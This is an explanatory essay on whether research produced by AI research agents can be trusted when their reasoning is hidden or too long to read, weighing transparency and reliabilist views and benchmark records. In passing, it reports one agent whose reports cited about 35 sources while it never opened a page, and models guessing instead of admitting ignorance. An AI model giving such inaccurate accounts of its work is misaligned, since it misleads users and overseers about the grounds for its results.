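# Can AI-generated research be trusted when its reasoning is opaque to the user?

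## What the user of AI research can and cannot see

AI-generated research is any report, analysis, proof or finding whose substance an AI system produced, regardless of who set the question. Much of it comes from research agents, which are AI systems that search, read, run code and write up results over many steps with little human input. Google launched one, Deep Research, in December 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have their own. A user types a question and minutes later gets several pages of prose with links. Related systems, usually run with help from specialists, analyse laboratory data and prove theorems.

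Users of AI-generated research usually cannot follow how the system reached its results. Companies withhold part of the process, part would mean nothing to a human reader, and the rest is longer than anyone will read. People still act on the results, which raises the question of whether they can have good grounds for doing so.

### From the question to the report

Take an invented case. A retired teacher asks a research agent whether a daily creatine supplement improves memory in people over sixty.

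The agent starts by writing a plan that splits the question into smaller ones: which trials exist, what doses they used, how they measured memory, and whether the supplement harms the kidneys. ChatGPT shows the user this plan and lets her change it before the work begins, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google's agent pauses for this review only if the developer building on it turns the pause on, according to the settings in Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

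The system then runs its searches, about 80 for a typical question by Google's estimate and up to 160 in the more thorough version. Many systems divide this work. In the usual arrangement, which *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes, a lead agent keeps the plan and gives separate tasks to sub-agents, perhaps one on memory trials and another on kidney safety. Each sub-agent searches on its own and returns its findings. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long searches, the sub-agents are told not to assume that the reader has seen their thinking or their tool calls (the searches and page visits). So the lead agent gets conclusions without the work behind them, much as the teacher will later. While the searches run, she sees a progress display, and in ChatGPT she can interrupt to change the focus.

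An agent that cites a trial report may have opened it and searched inside it, or may have relied only on what the search engine returned, and the link looks the same to the teacher either way. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, ran two agents 18 times each on a business comparison. The agent using an OpenAI model opened official documents and searched within them. The agent using an Anthropic model never opened a page, though it had a tool for doing so, and its reports still cited 35 sources on average.

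If the trials report numbers, the agent may write a short program to average them. This is safer than having the language model calculate the average itself, since running a script reduces errors, as Lotz and Wenzel (2026) note in *Research with AI Agents*. The teacher then sees the average in a sentence, or perhaps a chart. To learn which trials it includes and how they were weighted, she would have to read the script, if she has access to it and can read code.

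The agent also relies on some trials and leaves out others. The user never specified what "improves memory" means, so the agent chooses a definition, such as recalling a list of words or scoring higher on a general test of thinking. She cannot see that it made these choices unless the write-up gives the reasons for them.

Writing the report is the last step. Usually, a review agent makes sure that claims cite a source, and the report then goes to the user. ChatGPT adds a list of the sources and an activity history.

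*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formalises this process as a loop. At each step the agent takes one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise), and the output is added to the material for the next step. Searching and reading bring in outside evidence, while the other three actions produce only internal working notes. The teacher could fetch the outside evidence herself as long as the web pages stay up, but the working notes exist only in that run.

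This complicates the report's provenance, the record of which sources, data and earlier work a result came from. Human annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes, could look for the origin of a sentence in the plan, the sub-agents' one-page notes, or a numbered list of web addresses that the sub-agents had verified. Under their guidelines, they had to consider even the titles in that list, because the writing agent might have drawn on a title alone. When the teacher sees a sentence with a link to a trial, the sentence may paraphrase a note about the trial, and the teacher can't tell this from the link.

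### What makes a process opaque

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. An element is relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result is justified. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

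Opacity depends on both the person (X) and the time (t). Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to write down. In the creatine case, a pharmacologist may see at once why the agent set aside a single-dose trial, while the teacher may not. If the teacher spends a week reading the trials, the report will be less opaque to her by the end of that week.

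The word "all" also makes the definition very demanding. A large human collaboration fails it too, since no single member understands every part of the work. Humphreys acknowledges the parallel but argues that the sources of opacity in computing are very different, because the calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce them. Opacity alone can't be a reason to reject a result, or we would have to reject nearly all modern science. Because much depends on what causes the opacity, Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning sorted it into three kinds, and *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* concludes that a policy should attend to the source of the particular opacity. For research agents, it helps to separate four sources.

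**The computation inside the network.** A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one, by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers fixed during training. An engineer with access to the model could print out every multiplication behind the creatine report, but the printout would not show why one trial was given more weight than another. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's similar point that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape with nothing in it labelled turbulence or temperature. Of the four, the network's computation is the nearest to essential opacity. Other AI systems are opaque in this way too. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares language models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures,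 and says that nobody knows what statistical associations AlphaFold has found, though they seem to work.

Before answering, current models write out a **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. The trace is in ordinary language, so a person could read it, but the large companies mostly don't release it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on Anthropic's current models the field is empty unless they request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from the GPT-5.5 generation, describes much the same policy of hiding the raw reasoning and providing summaries on request. Google's consumer app shows the model's thoughts in a panel as it works, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, while its service for developers leaves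 thought summaries off by default.

There are exceptions. OpenAI also publishes models that anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software built on those can return the full trace. But even a celebrated result may come with less than it seems to. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. It had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. This kind of opacity is a business decision, and a company could end it tomorrow. (Whether a complete trace would report what actually led the model to its answer is another matter.)

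**What the agent searched for and left out.** Suppose every sentence in the creatine report is true and every link supports its sentence. The report can still mislead if the agent happened on favourable trials early, searched for more of the same and stopped. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how far this can go. They fixed a pool of $N$ documents for each question and gave each document a score $Y_i$ between −1 and 1 for how strongly it supported one side or the other. The conclusion that the whole pool supports is then the plain average,

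$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i,$$

and the conclusion an agent would draw is the same average over only the documents it read. On 200 medical review questions, with 3,169 studies between them, the researchers kept each pool the same and changed only the order of the search results. Putting supporting studies first instead of opposing ones moved the agents' average by about 0.24 on that scale. The agents used fairly small models and searched for only four rounds, so the figure probably doesn't carry over to a product that runs eighty searches. The mechanism might well carry over, though, and as Xiao and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the report alone whether it operated.

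An agent chooses the standards for a comparison as well as the sources. Sharma and Suchdev asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet with special attention to long-term growth. Neither agent asked what that meant. Six of the twelve reports named a company with the stronger growth prospects. In four of these, the OpenAI-based agent took risk or predictability into account and picked Microsoft. In the other two, the Anthropic-based agent judged by the pace of growth and picked Alphabet. This is a tiny sample from one task on one day, but a reader with only one of those reports could not have known that the answer depended on a standard she hadn't chosen. The Anthropic-based agent's sources also varied, with any two reports across all its runs sharing on average 5% of their cited sources.

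Even if a company released every query, page, note and line of reasoning, the record would be too long for users to read in practice. Google estimates that a typical task takes in about 250,000 tokens, 50 to 70% of which the system has already processed once. That leaves roughly 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new material. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb, this is about 55,000 to 95,000 words, the length of a novel. Most tasks finish within twenty minutes, but the teacher would need four to six hours just to read the input, before judging any of it. The more thorough version takes in over three times as much. Lotz and Wenzel, who write for medical researchers, conclude that the recorded steps of complex agents are too extensive for human review. Even with nothing kept secret, the process would still be opaque, in Humphreys's terms, to anyone who had not read the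 record, which in practice means everyone.

### Trust, and who is in a position to check

Researchers who study how people work with machines separate trust from reliance, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains. Trust is how a person regards an agent when she can't be sure of the outcome, while reliance is what she decides to do. The teacher may buy the creatine because the report favoured it and she has no time to look further, while privately doubting the report. In that case she relies on it without trusting it. She may also believe every word and buy nothing. Asking whether AI-generated research can be trusted means asking whether someone in her position has good grounds for taking the result to be correct, and neither her purchase nor her belief settles that.

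A lay reader and a pharmacologist can both click on a link to a trial, but only the pharmacologist can tell whether the trial was any good. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that citations alone do not give a user access to the grounds for a claim. Lotz and Wenzel go further and argue that people who have never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. Even the pharmacologist may lack the expertise to judge statistics code the agent wrote, and knowing pharmacology does not let her see the agent's hidden reasoning trace.

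An expert can verify a report's claims or critique the research, and the two are easily confused. Verification means establishing that a claim is correct using evidence that does not depend on trusting the system. The pharmacologist verifies the average effect if she recomputes it from the published trials. Critique means finding where and why research may be wrong, incomplete or badly framed. She might object that the trials were too short to support any conclusion about taking the supplement daily for years, and this objection stands even if the average is exactly right. Speeding up research means getting results sooner, or getting more of them in the same time. It does not automatically speed up verification or critique, so checking may not keep up.

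There are three main views on when an opaque result deserves trust. On the first, which Durán (2025) calls transparency in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, a result deserves trust only if people can examine the reasoning that led to it. Reliabilists, including Durán, think that evidence of a process's reliability, especially a good enough record of accurate results, can justify trust without insight into its steps. On the third view, a result deserves trust if somebody can check the result itself, regardless of how the system found it or how often it has been right before.

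## The view that research must come with reasoning people can examine

A mathematician who doubts a theorem can check whether each line of its proof follows from the ones before. If every line does, the theorem is proved, no matter who wrote the proof or how often that person has been right. Holders of the transparency view think research in general deserves to be believed in much the same way, because someone can check the steps from the evidence to the conclusion and find them sound.

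Humphreys compared computer simulations with mathematical proofs when he defined epistemic opacity, and Durán spells out the argument behind the comparison. Mathematicians can survey proofs, and often do, which justifies their results. Nobody can survey a computer simulation in this way. Anyone who thinks surveying is what justifies a result must therefore find a way to make the computation surveyable or accept that its output is unjustified.

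In a 2004 book that Durán quotes, Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step, and argued that it would then become transparent. On this account speed causes the opacity, and since nobody can do without the speed, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". Defenders of transparency therefore rely on his explanation of opacity, although he had already rejected their demand for transparency. His thought experiment also fits language models rather badly, since examining every multiplication would not explain a model's output. Boge identifies a further dimension of opacity, which is that people don't know what an AI system has learned.

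### What a critic needs to see

The case for transparency looks stronger if we consider the people who doubt a result instead of those who accept it. Outside mathematics, most good reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can force someone to give up a conclusion while keeping all the premises. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the epistemologist Pollock gives the example of a person who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. When she sees a black swan in Australia, she has to give up that conclusion, even though she is still right that the earlier swans were white.

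Pollock calls the black swan a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may have got it right by accident, but Herbert's word no longer supports the claim.

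Both kinds of objection could arise over the creatine report. Suppose it concludes, based on an average over eight trials, that the supplement modestly improves memory. A pharmacologist might know of a large, careful trial that found no effect and is missing from the report. She could raise this as a rebutting objection without the agent's help, because she can read both the report's conclusion and the published trial.

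If two of the eight papers describe the same patients, and the agent's script counted those patients twice, the average doesn't support the conclusion, whether or not creatine works. This is an undercutting objection. To make it, the pharmacologist has to know which eight papers went into the average and how the script combined them. If the report gives only the average and a couple of links, the objection will probably never occur to her.

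Contrary evidence on its own often leads to a stalemate. In another of Pollock's examples, Jones comes into a windowless room and says it is raining, and then Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and says it isn't. Someone with nothing else to go on should believe neither of them. A pharmacologist whose one good trial contradicts a report from a usually reliable agent may be stuck in the same way if she can't examine the agent's reasoning. If she can examine it and show that patients were counted twice, the report no longer gives her reason to doubt her trial, and she knows what to correct.

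But a reader can sometimes undercut a conclusion without seeing how it was reached. Simon attacked Herbert's competence without looking into how Herbert had formed his opinion about swans. Similarly, a reader who learns that an agent regularly cites pages it never opened can discount its next report. Researchers can also find bad inferences by experimenting on a system from the outside. Durán describes an image classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Masking part of a picture and checking whether the label changes can expose this kind of fault.

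Such experiments need a system that people can run repeatedly on controlled inputs. A research report usually comes from a single run, and a second run may find different sources. Outside evidence can therefore justify discounting an agent, or a whole class of its reports, but a critic generally has to see how the agent produced a particular report to show where that report went wrong.

### Koskinen's argument from accountability

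The philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen begins her argument in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) with the way scientists depend on one another.

1. Teams now produce much of science, and no member can vouch for the whole result. Scientists often lack the expertise even to check what a colleague has done.
2. To manage this dependence scientists need trust, which is more than reliance. Someone who trusts can suffer betrayal, while someone who merely relies can only suffer disappointment.
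3. This trust needs rational grounds, which scientists supply through training, peer review and records that let other experts check the work if the need arises.
4. Only agents who can take responsibility for their actions are fit objects of trust. An instrument can't, so a scientist who uses one she doesn't understand trusts the people who built it and do understand it.
5. Many AI systems are essentially opaque, even to their developers. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work.

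If this is right, a scientist who uses such a system to justify a claim relies on it blindly. Koskinen calls the system an epistemic quasi-agent because it fills the role of a colleague but cannot take responsibility for its contribution.

This view depends heavily on the distinction between trust and reliance, which is drawn partly because colleagues make judgement calls. A researcher who sorts brain scans into healthy and diseased has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a case. Her collaborators can ask what standard she used and object if they find it unacceptable. A neural network trained to sort the same scans also ends up with some balance between the two errors, but possibly nobody chose that balance or can state it. In a 2024 rejoinder to a critic, Koskinen asked that someone be able to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual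 ones.

She limits the argument by agreeing with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when scientists use a system only to come up with a hypothesis and then justify it by other means. So a chemist may take a candidate molecule from any source, provided she runs the laboratory tests herself.

Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that science does not need trust. He distinguishes trusting a colleague, which means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, from relying on her, which means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on hitters in this sense. The best career batting average on record is .366, so a manager expects even the best hitter to fail more often than not. Machery thinks scientists could work with each other on the same terms, and would be justified in doing so if they went by genuine signs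 of competence and intention.

This weakens Koskinen's argument, but it helps the case for AI systems less than one might expect. It is far from clear what would count as a sign that a research agent is trying to report only what it has good reason to report. Machery also describes a lost hiker who follows an unsure stranger's directions and asks again when he meets someone else. Relying on a source in this way, instead of trusting it, makes further checking more important, so the pharmacologist would still want to see the list of trials.

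Other critics do not dispute the role of trust between people, but argue that scientists can use an opaque system without it. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes this argument using the example of AlphaFold2. Like Koskinen, *Foundation models for research* (2025) reserves trust for people and their organisations. It accepts reliance on AI agents but not trust in them, so that it stays clear who is responsible.

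### Scientists already accept work they cannot check

The obvious objection to the transparency view is that human science doesn't meet its standard either. Hardwig (1985) made this point in *Epistemic Dependence*. He describes a layman who has not done the research behind a claim, couldn't do it, can't assess the evidence and might not even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layman may still believe the claim rationally if he has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. Otherwise we would have to say that people become less rational as their culture's knowledge grows.

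Experts are in the same position when they rely on one another. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving charmed particles. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analysed the data then spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig concludes that if such work yields knowledge, either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole has that knowledge.

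Koskinen, who is defending the tradition Hardwig founded, accepts all of this. She replies that in the physics case somebody understands each part and can answer for it. Hardwig's account supports her, because he insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics collaboration, it ends with the people who measured the events. If a scientist asks why an opaque classifier put one of a million images in a certain category, the chain may end with nobody. Neither philosopher investigates the empirical question of how often a human collaboration could really find the person who knows, years later and with half the team gone.

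A literature report like the one on creatine falls somewhere between these cases. The people who ran the trials have the evidence, and the teacher could in principle read their papers herself. But to learn why the agent left a trial out, she has only the agent to rely on, because no person made that decision.

*Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters, 2024) raises the harder objection that human minds are opaque too, even to their owners. A scientist who explains why she classified a scan as she did may be giving a plausible story, constructed afterwards, that leaves out the real causes of her decision. If trust required access to everything that produced a judgement, nobody could trust any scientist.

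Koskinen had anticipated this, arguing that in science the justification of a claim is public and need not resemble the thinking that led to it. Nobody asks what a mathematician was thinking, because the written proof has to justify the result by itself. With an opaque AI system, there may be no such independent justification, only a rough, after-the-fact analysis of some features of the process.

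In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) challenges this answer. He argues that if a public justification need not include the inner workings, opacity is no longer the objection, and an AI system could meet the standard as well as a person can. He imagines a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's by pointing to the plaques on a scan, her training and her past accuracy. Software can already highlight the features that most influenced a classifier, and developers can test those highlights by masking the features or comparing several methods. Koskinen doesn't think this gives researchers what they need to judge whether a classification is acceptable. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof and that the current ones may need much improvement.

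Peters is right that Koskinen's answer changes what defenders of the transparency view can ask for. They have to ask for a written argument that would support the conclusion if sound, rather than access to the mind or the machine. That seems to me a better version of the view, and it is closer to the comparison with proof, since mathematicians survey a text.

It also separates research agents from the image classifiers and simulations that Koskinen had in mind in 2023. A classifier outputs labels, but an agent writes prose and code, so it can state its rule for including trials, list the ones it rejected and attach the script. When a report lacks these, the cause is usually a product decision, not the nature of neural networks. Koskinen sets trade secrets aside as irrelevant to her argument, but they prevent the pharmacologist's objection just as effectively.

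### When a researcher signs for the output

If the pharmacologist puts her name to the creatine report, there is a person accountable for it. Whether she fills the gap Koskinen describes depends on what taking responsibility involves.

Peters distinguishes two meanings of taking responsibility for a system. In the stronger one, which he attributes to Koskinen, a person can take responsibility only if she fully understands how the system works inside. In the weaker one, she has to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks the stronger meaning is untenable. Parents don't know what goes on in their three-year-old's brain, yet they commonly have to pay for what the child breaks. He also worries that the stronger meaning would give AI companies an excuse to disown their products, since they could point out that nobody understands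 them.

Koskinen replied that moral and legal responsibility don't require this kind of understanding. A developer can be to blame for a tool yet unable to take what she calls informed epistemic responsibility for it. Signing a scientific paper has long made people responsible in the moral and legal sense without guaranteeing that they understood the work. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds that senior co-authors bear responsibility for a dishonest colleague's misconduct because they trusted him blindly. Readers could blame them because their names were on the paper, but could not infer that they had looked at the data.

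So Koskinen's answer to Hardwig still holds when someone signs a report without knowing the reasoning behind it. If the pharmacologist read the report, found it sensible and signed, the teacher can hold her to account when it turns out to be wrong. But if the teacher asks why the agent dropped a certain trial, the pharmacologist can only guess. Koskinen considers a similar proposal, that a scientist and her AI system might count as one extended agent, with the human answering for both. On one version, the human must be able to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen objects that a scientist will notice if a classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but may well miss an equally serious error that is less absurd.

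The answer fails if the pharmacologist did the work behind her signature. If she read the trials, wrote down her own rule for including them and recomputed the average, she has the evidence herself and can defend every choice. The agent then only helped her find things, which Koskinen allows, but she has had to do much of the research again.

Peters's weaker meaning was supposed to be a middle position, but it fits developers better than the pharmacologist. He has in mind people who choose the training data, test the model, retrain it and work with scientists on what it should do. She has none of this control over a commercial agent, and often can't see its reasoning trace. The company's engineers do, but they know nothing about creatine and have never seen the report. She and the engineers can each answer for something, but there may be no one among them who can answer for the choice of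 trials.

Peters also suggests that responsibility comes in degrees, which is more useful to someone in her position. She could sign for the average she recomputed and the six trials she read, and say that she had not checked how the agent chose those trials. This would tell the teacher more than a signature covering the whole report.

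## The view that a good record is enough

On the transparency view, the agent's choice of trials is unjustified until someone checks it. A reliabilist would instead ask how often the agent chooses trials well. If it nearly always does, the teacher can be justified in believing the report, even though nobody can tell her why a particular trial is missing.

Alvin Goldman proposed this account of justification for beliefs in general in 1979. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted it to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. If a reliable simulation leads someone to believe a claim about its results, that person is justified in believing it, whether or not they know how the simulation works. A simulation is reliable if it tends to produce true results rather than false ones, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. In an example Durán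 and Formanek take from Goldman, getting a good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good one tomorrow more likely, but getting one by luck from a bad machine does not.

For Goldman, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out too much of what scientists do, since scientists spend a lot of effort testing their methods. Their version therefore requires reasons to think the tests are reliable too, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. On their version, the teacher's agent must be reliable and somebody must have evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence.

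### Evidence of reliability, and who has it

The strongest source, in their view, is verification and validation. Engineers verify a simulation by confirming that the program correctly solves its equations, and validate it by comparing its output with measurements. A statistician could verify a script that the agent wrote, but no equation defines a correct report on creatine. Validation applies better to AI models, because developers and independent testers run them on questions with known answers. The teacher can look up the scores, but many of them come from short questions rather than long reports, and often the developer publishes them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI kept changing Astra's published figures after its launch, so two users could find different records depending on when they looked.

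Robustness analysis means building several different models of the same thing and seeing where their results agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking regional populations linked by travel. Their results agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which gave researchers grounds to believe the timing. But the regional simulation showed 5 to 10% more of the population infected, because it lacked detail about who meets whom. The teacher could try something similar by putting her question to agents from two companies. Running one agent twice is a weaker test, because the models should differ in structure and not just in their starting conditions.

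The third source is a history of success and failure. A technique's past successes support new simulations built with it, and people learn to avoid techniques that have failed. The teacher has used her agent before, but she knows which of its past reports were right only if she checked them. The company sees far more use of the agent than she does, but it, too, rarely learns whether a report was correct.

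Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and notice when results fall outside the expected range. The pharmacologist, unlike the teacher, can notice such results in the creatine report. But the pharmacologist's expectations would be a poor guide if the agent had found something new.

A lay user can therefore get published test scores and a comparison between agents, and for the rest she depends on other people.

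### Why Durán asks for more than accuracy

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He replaces the four sources with an open-ended set of "reliability indicators" of three types. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and error handling. The second covers the algorithm's connection to scientific knowledge, including its builders' expertise. The third is social and covers how other researchers debate, test and try to replicate the outputs. No single indicator determines whether an algorithm is reliable, and the weight of each depends on the algorithm and its use.

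The change matters because accuracy is no longer enough. Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos of criminals from those of non-criminals. On more than 1,850 photos, it scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels, performance fell to about chance, which suggests that the network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that the network's result still did not justify anyone in believing that a person was a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the system did not include.

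A stricter reliabilist might object that Durán tacitly requires understanding as well as reliability. If the network really were right about 95% of new faces, it would be a reliable process, however silly the theory behind it. But Wu and Zhang's score came from one collection of photos, and Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied one. He also distinguishes an algorithm's reliability, which is its propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, from its track record, which is only evidence of reliability.

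An accurate system may also predict something other than what its users assume. In another of Durán's cases, a network that predicted risk for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but the data reflected differences in the care patients had received, while doctors assumed the predictions were for patients under the same care.

A research agent is hard to place in this scheme. Its model was trained on a great deal of pharmacology, but nobody built pharmacological theory into it. Durán allows that the output of a system without such theory can still be justified if researchers later assess it against what they know, with clinical trials where necessary. Much of the justification would then come from that assessment rather than from the agent's record.

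### AlphaFold2 and the case for reliance without insight

Jakob Ortmann uses AlphaFold2 in *Of Opaque Oracles* as a counterexample to Koskinen's view that relying on opaque AI is blind. AlphaFold2 uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape it folds into. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold2, compares the system to Kepler's laws, which gave accurate orbits before Newton found the principles behind them. Biologists haven't extracted comparable principles from AlphaFold2, yet they use it constantly.

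There is good evidence that AlphaFold2 works. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask entrants to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters have already determined the shapes but not yet published them, so entrants can't look up the answers or adjust their systems to fit them. AlphaFold2 won in 2020 by a wide margin.

AlphaFold2 also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, so a biologist can use the parts with high scores and treat the rest with caution. The scores are informative but rough. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the low-scoring parts into three kinds and finds that one kind, called near-predictive, can still be close to the true structure.

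Ortmann's condition for relying on such a system is that trustworthy researchers have tested it and found it reliable in the context in question. This keeps part of Koskinen's view, because someone must still be accountable, but the testers can fill that role even if nobody can explain the network. This seems right for AlphaFold2, though the system's wide use alone would not show that. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, does take its adoption as evidence that scientists "valued the result, not the process".

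The conclusion applies only "for the context in question". AlphaFold's success with proteins that settle into a single shape was a poor guide to its performance on proteins that switch between two stable shapes. Lauren Porter's team at the US National Institutes of Health tested it on these shape-switching proteins. According to Chemistry World, the methods they tried correctly identified one of seven that were new to the system.

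Reliance on a system may also affect what scientists study next. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) studied 530,495 proteins and found that AlphaFold2 increased experimental work but moved it towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. Where usable predictions covered a whole protein, scientists deposited 41% more experimental structures, and follow-up deposits on proteins already studied rose by 64%. If experiments cluster near existing knowledge, evidence about how well the system performs further from it will probably accumulate more slowly.

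Ortmann's argument is harder to apply to research agents. AlphaFold2 does one kind of task, and an experiment can later show whether it was right. The teacher's agent will take almost any question, and there is no correct report on creatine to check its report against.

### Choosing the class of questions

The creatine report can be classed as a report by this agent, a medical report, a report about supplements, or a report on a question with few good trials. The agent may have a different success rate in each class, and computational reliabilism doesn't determine which rate the teacher should use. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Durán and Formanek touch on it when they warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one. The problem is especially awkward for research, since a new question may lie outside every class for which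 anyone has a record.

Take an invented agent that is right on 95% of routine questions, which the literature already answers, and on 60% of novel ones. Its developer tests it on a set in which nine questions out of ten are routine and publishes the average:

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915.$$

A user who knows only this average, and has no reason to think her question unusual, should be about 91.5% confident in the answer. If she learns that her question is novel, that figure no longer applies, and she can't work out the right one from the average. Even if she knows that a tenth of the test questions were novel, the agent's accuracy on them could be anywhere from 15% (if it got every routine question right) to 100% (if it got about 91% of the routine questions right). She may reasonably suspect that novel questions are harder and lower her confidence, but she doesn't know enough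 to arrive at 60%.

With the two separate rates she could do much better. If she thinks there is a probability $h$ that her question is novel, her confidence should be

$$0.95(1-h) + 0.60h = 0.95 - 0.35h,$$

which is 77.5% when she considers the two equally likely. The agent would also average 77.5% on a test that was half novel, so a developer could raise the published figure by 14 points just by including more routine questions. Real averages have the same weakness, including the figure of about 79% of statements accurate that evaluators gave for Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research.

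### How uneven the records are

One public record covers what models do when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), has a measure it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

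This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model can lower it by saying it doesn't know.

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, so one model's record depends on a setting that the user of a finished product may never see.

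A model that knows more can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, had a hallucination rate of 8%. The test measures what models know without looking things up, so these rates don't transfer directly to an agent that searches the web. They matter most when a search finds nothing useful, which is more likely with a novel question.

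Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five of 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time. When they had to answer all sixteen tries in a family correctly, four for each variant, their average fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew under this test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

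These figures probably exaggerate the danger for someone reading a text report. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the text-only families, the top nine models were fully consistent 83 to 97% of the time.

The pattern of failures is more worrying for anyone choosing a class of questions. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its close variants. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three together accounted for 11. A user who had tested a model on those three would have had little warning about the fourth. Asking a second company's model might not have helped either, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts.

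Users also can't predict where a model will go wrong from what they find difficult themselves. The human testers were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found counting objects among the easiest tasks, but it was among the models' worst. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model had answered the familiar version of a question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed a changed detail or a false premise. A research agent that made this mistake with creatine might report the usual finding for young athletes when the teacher had asked about people over sixty.

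### Keeping records by type of task

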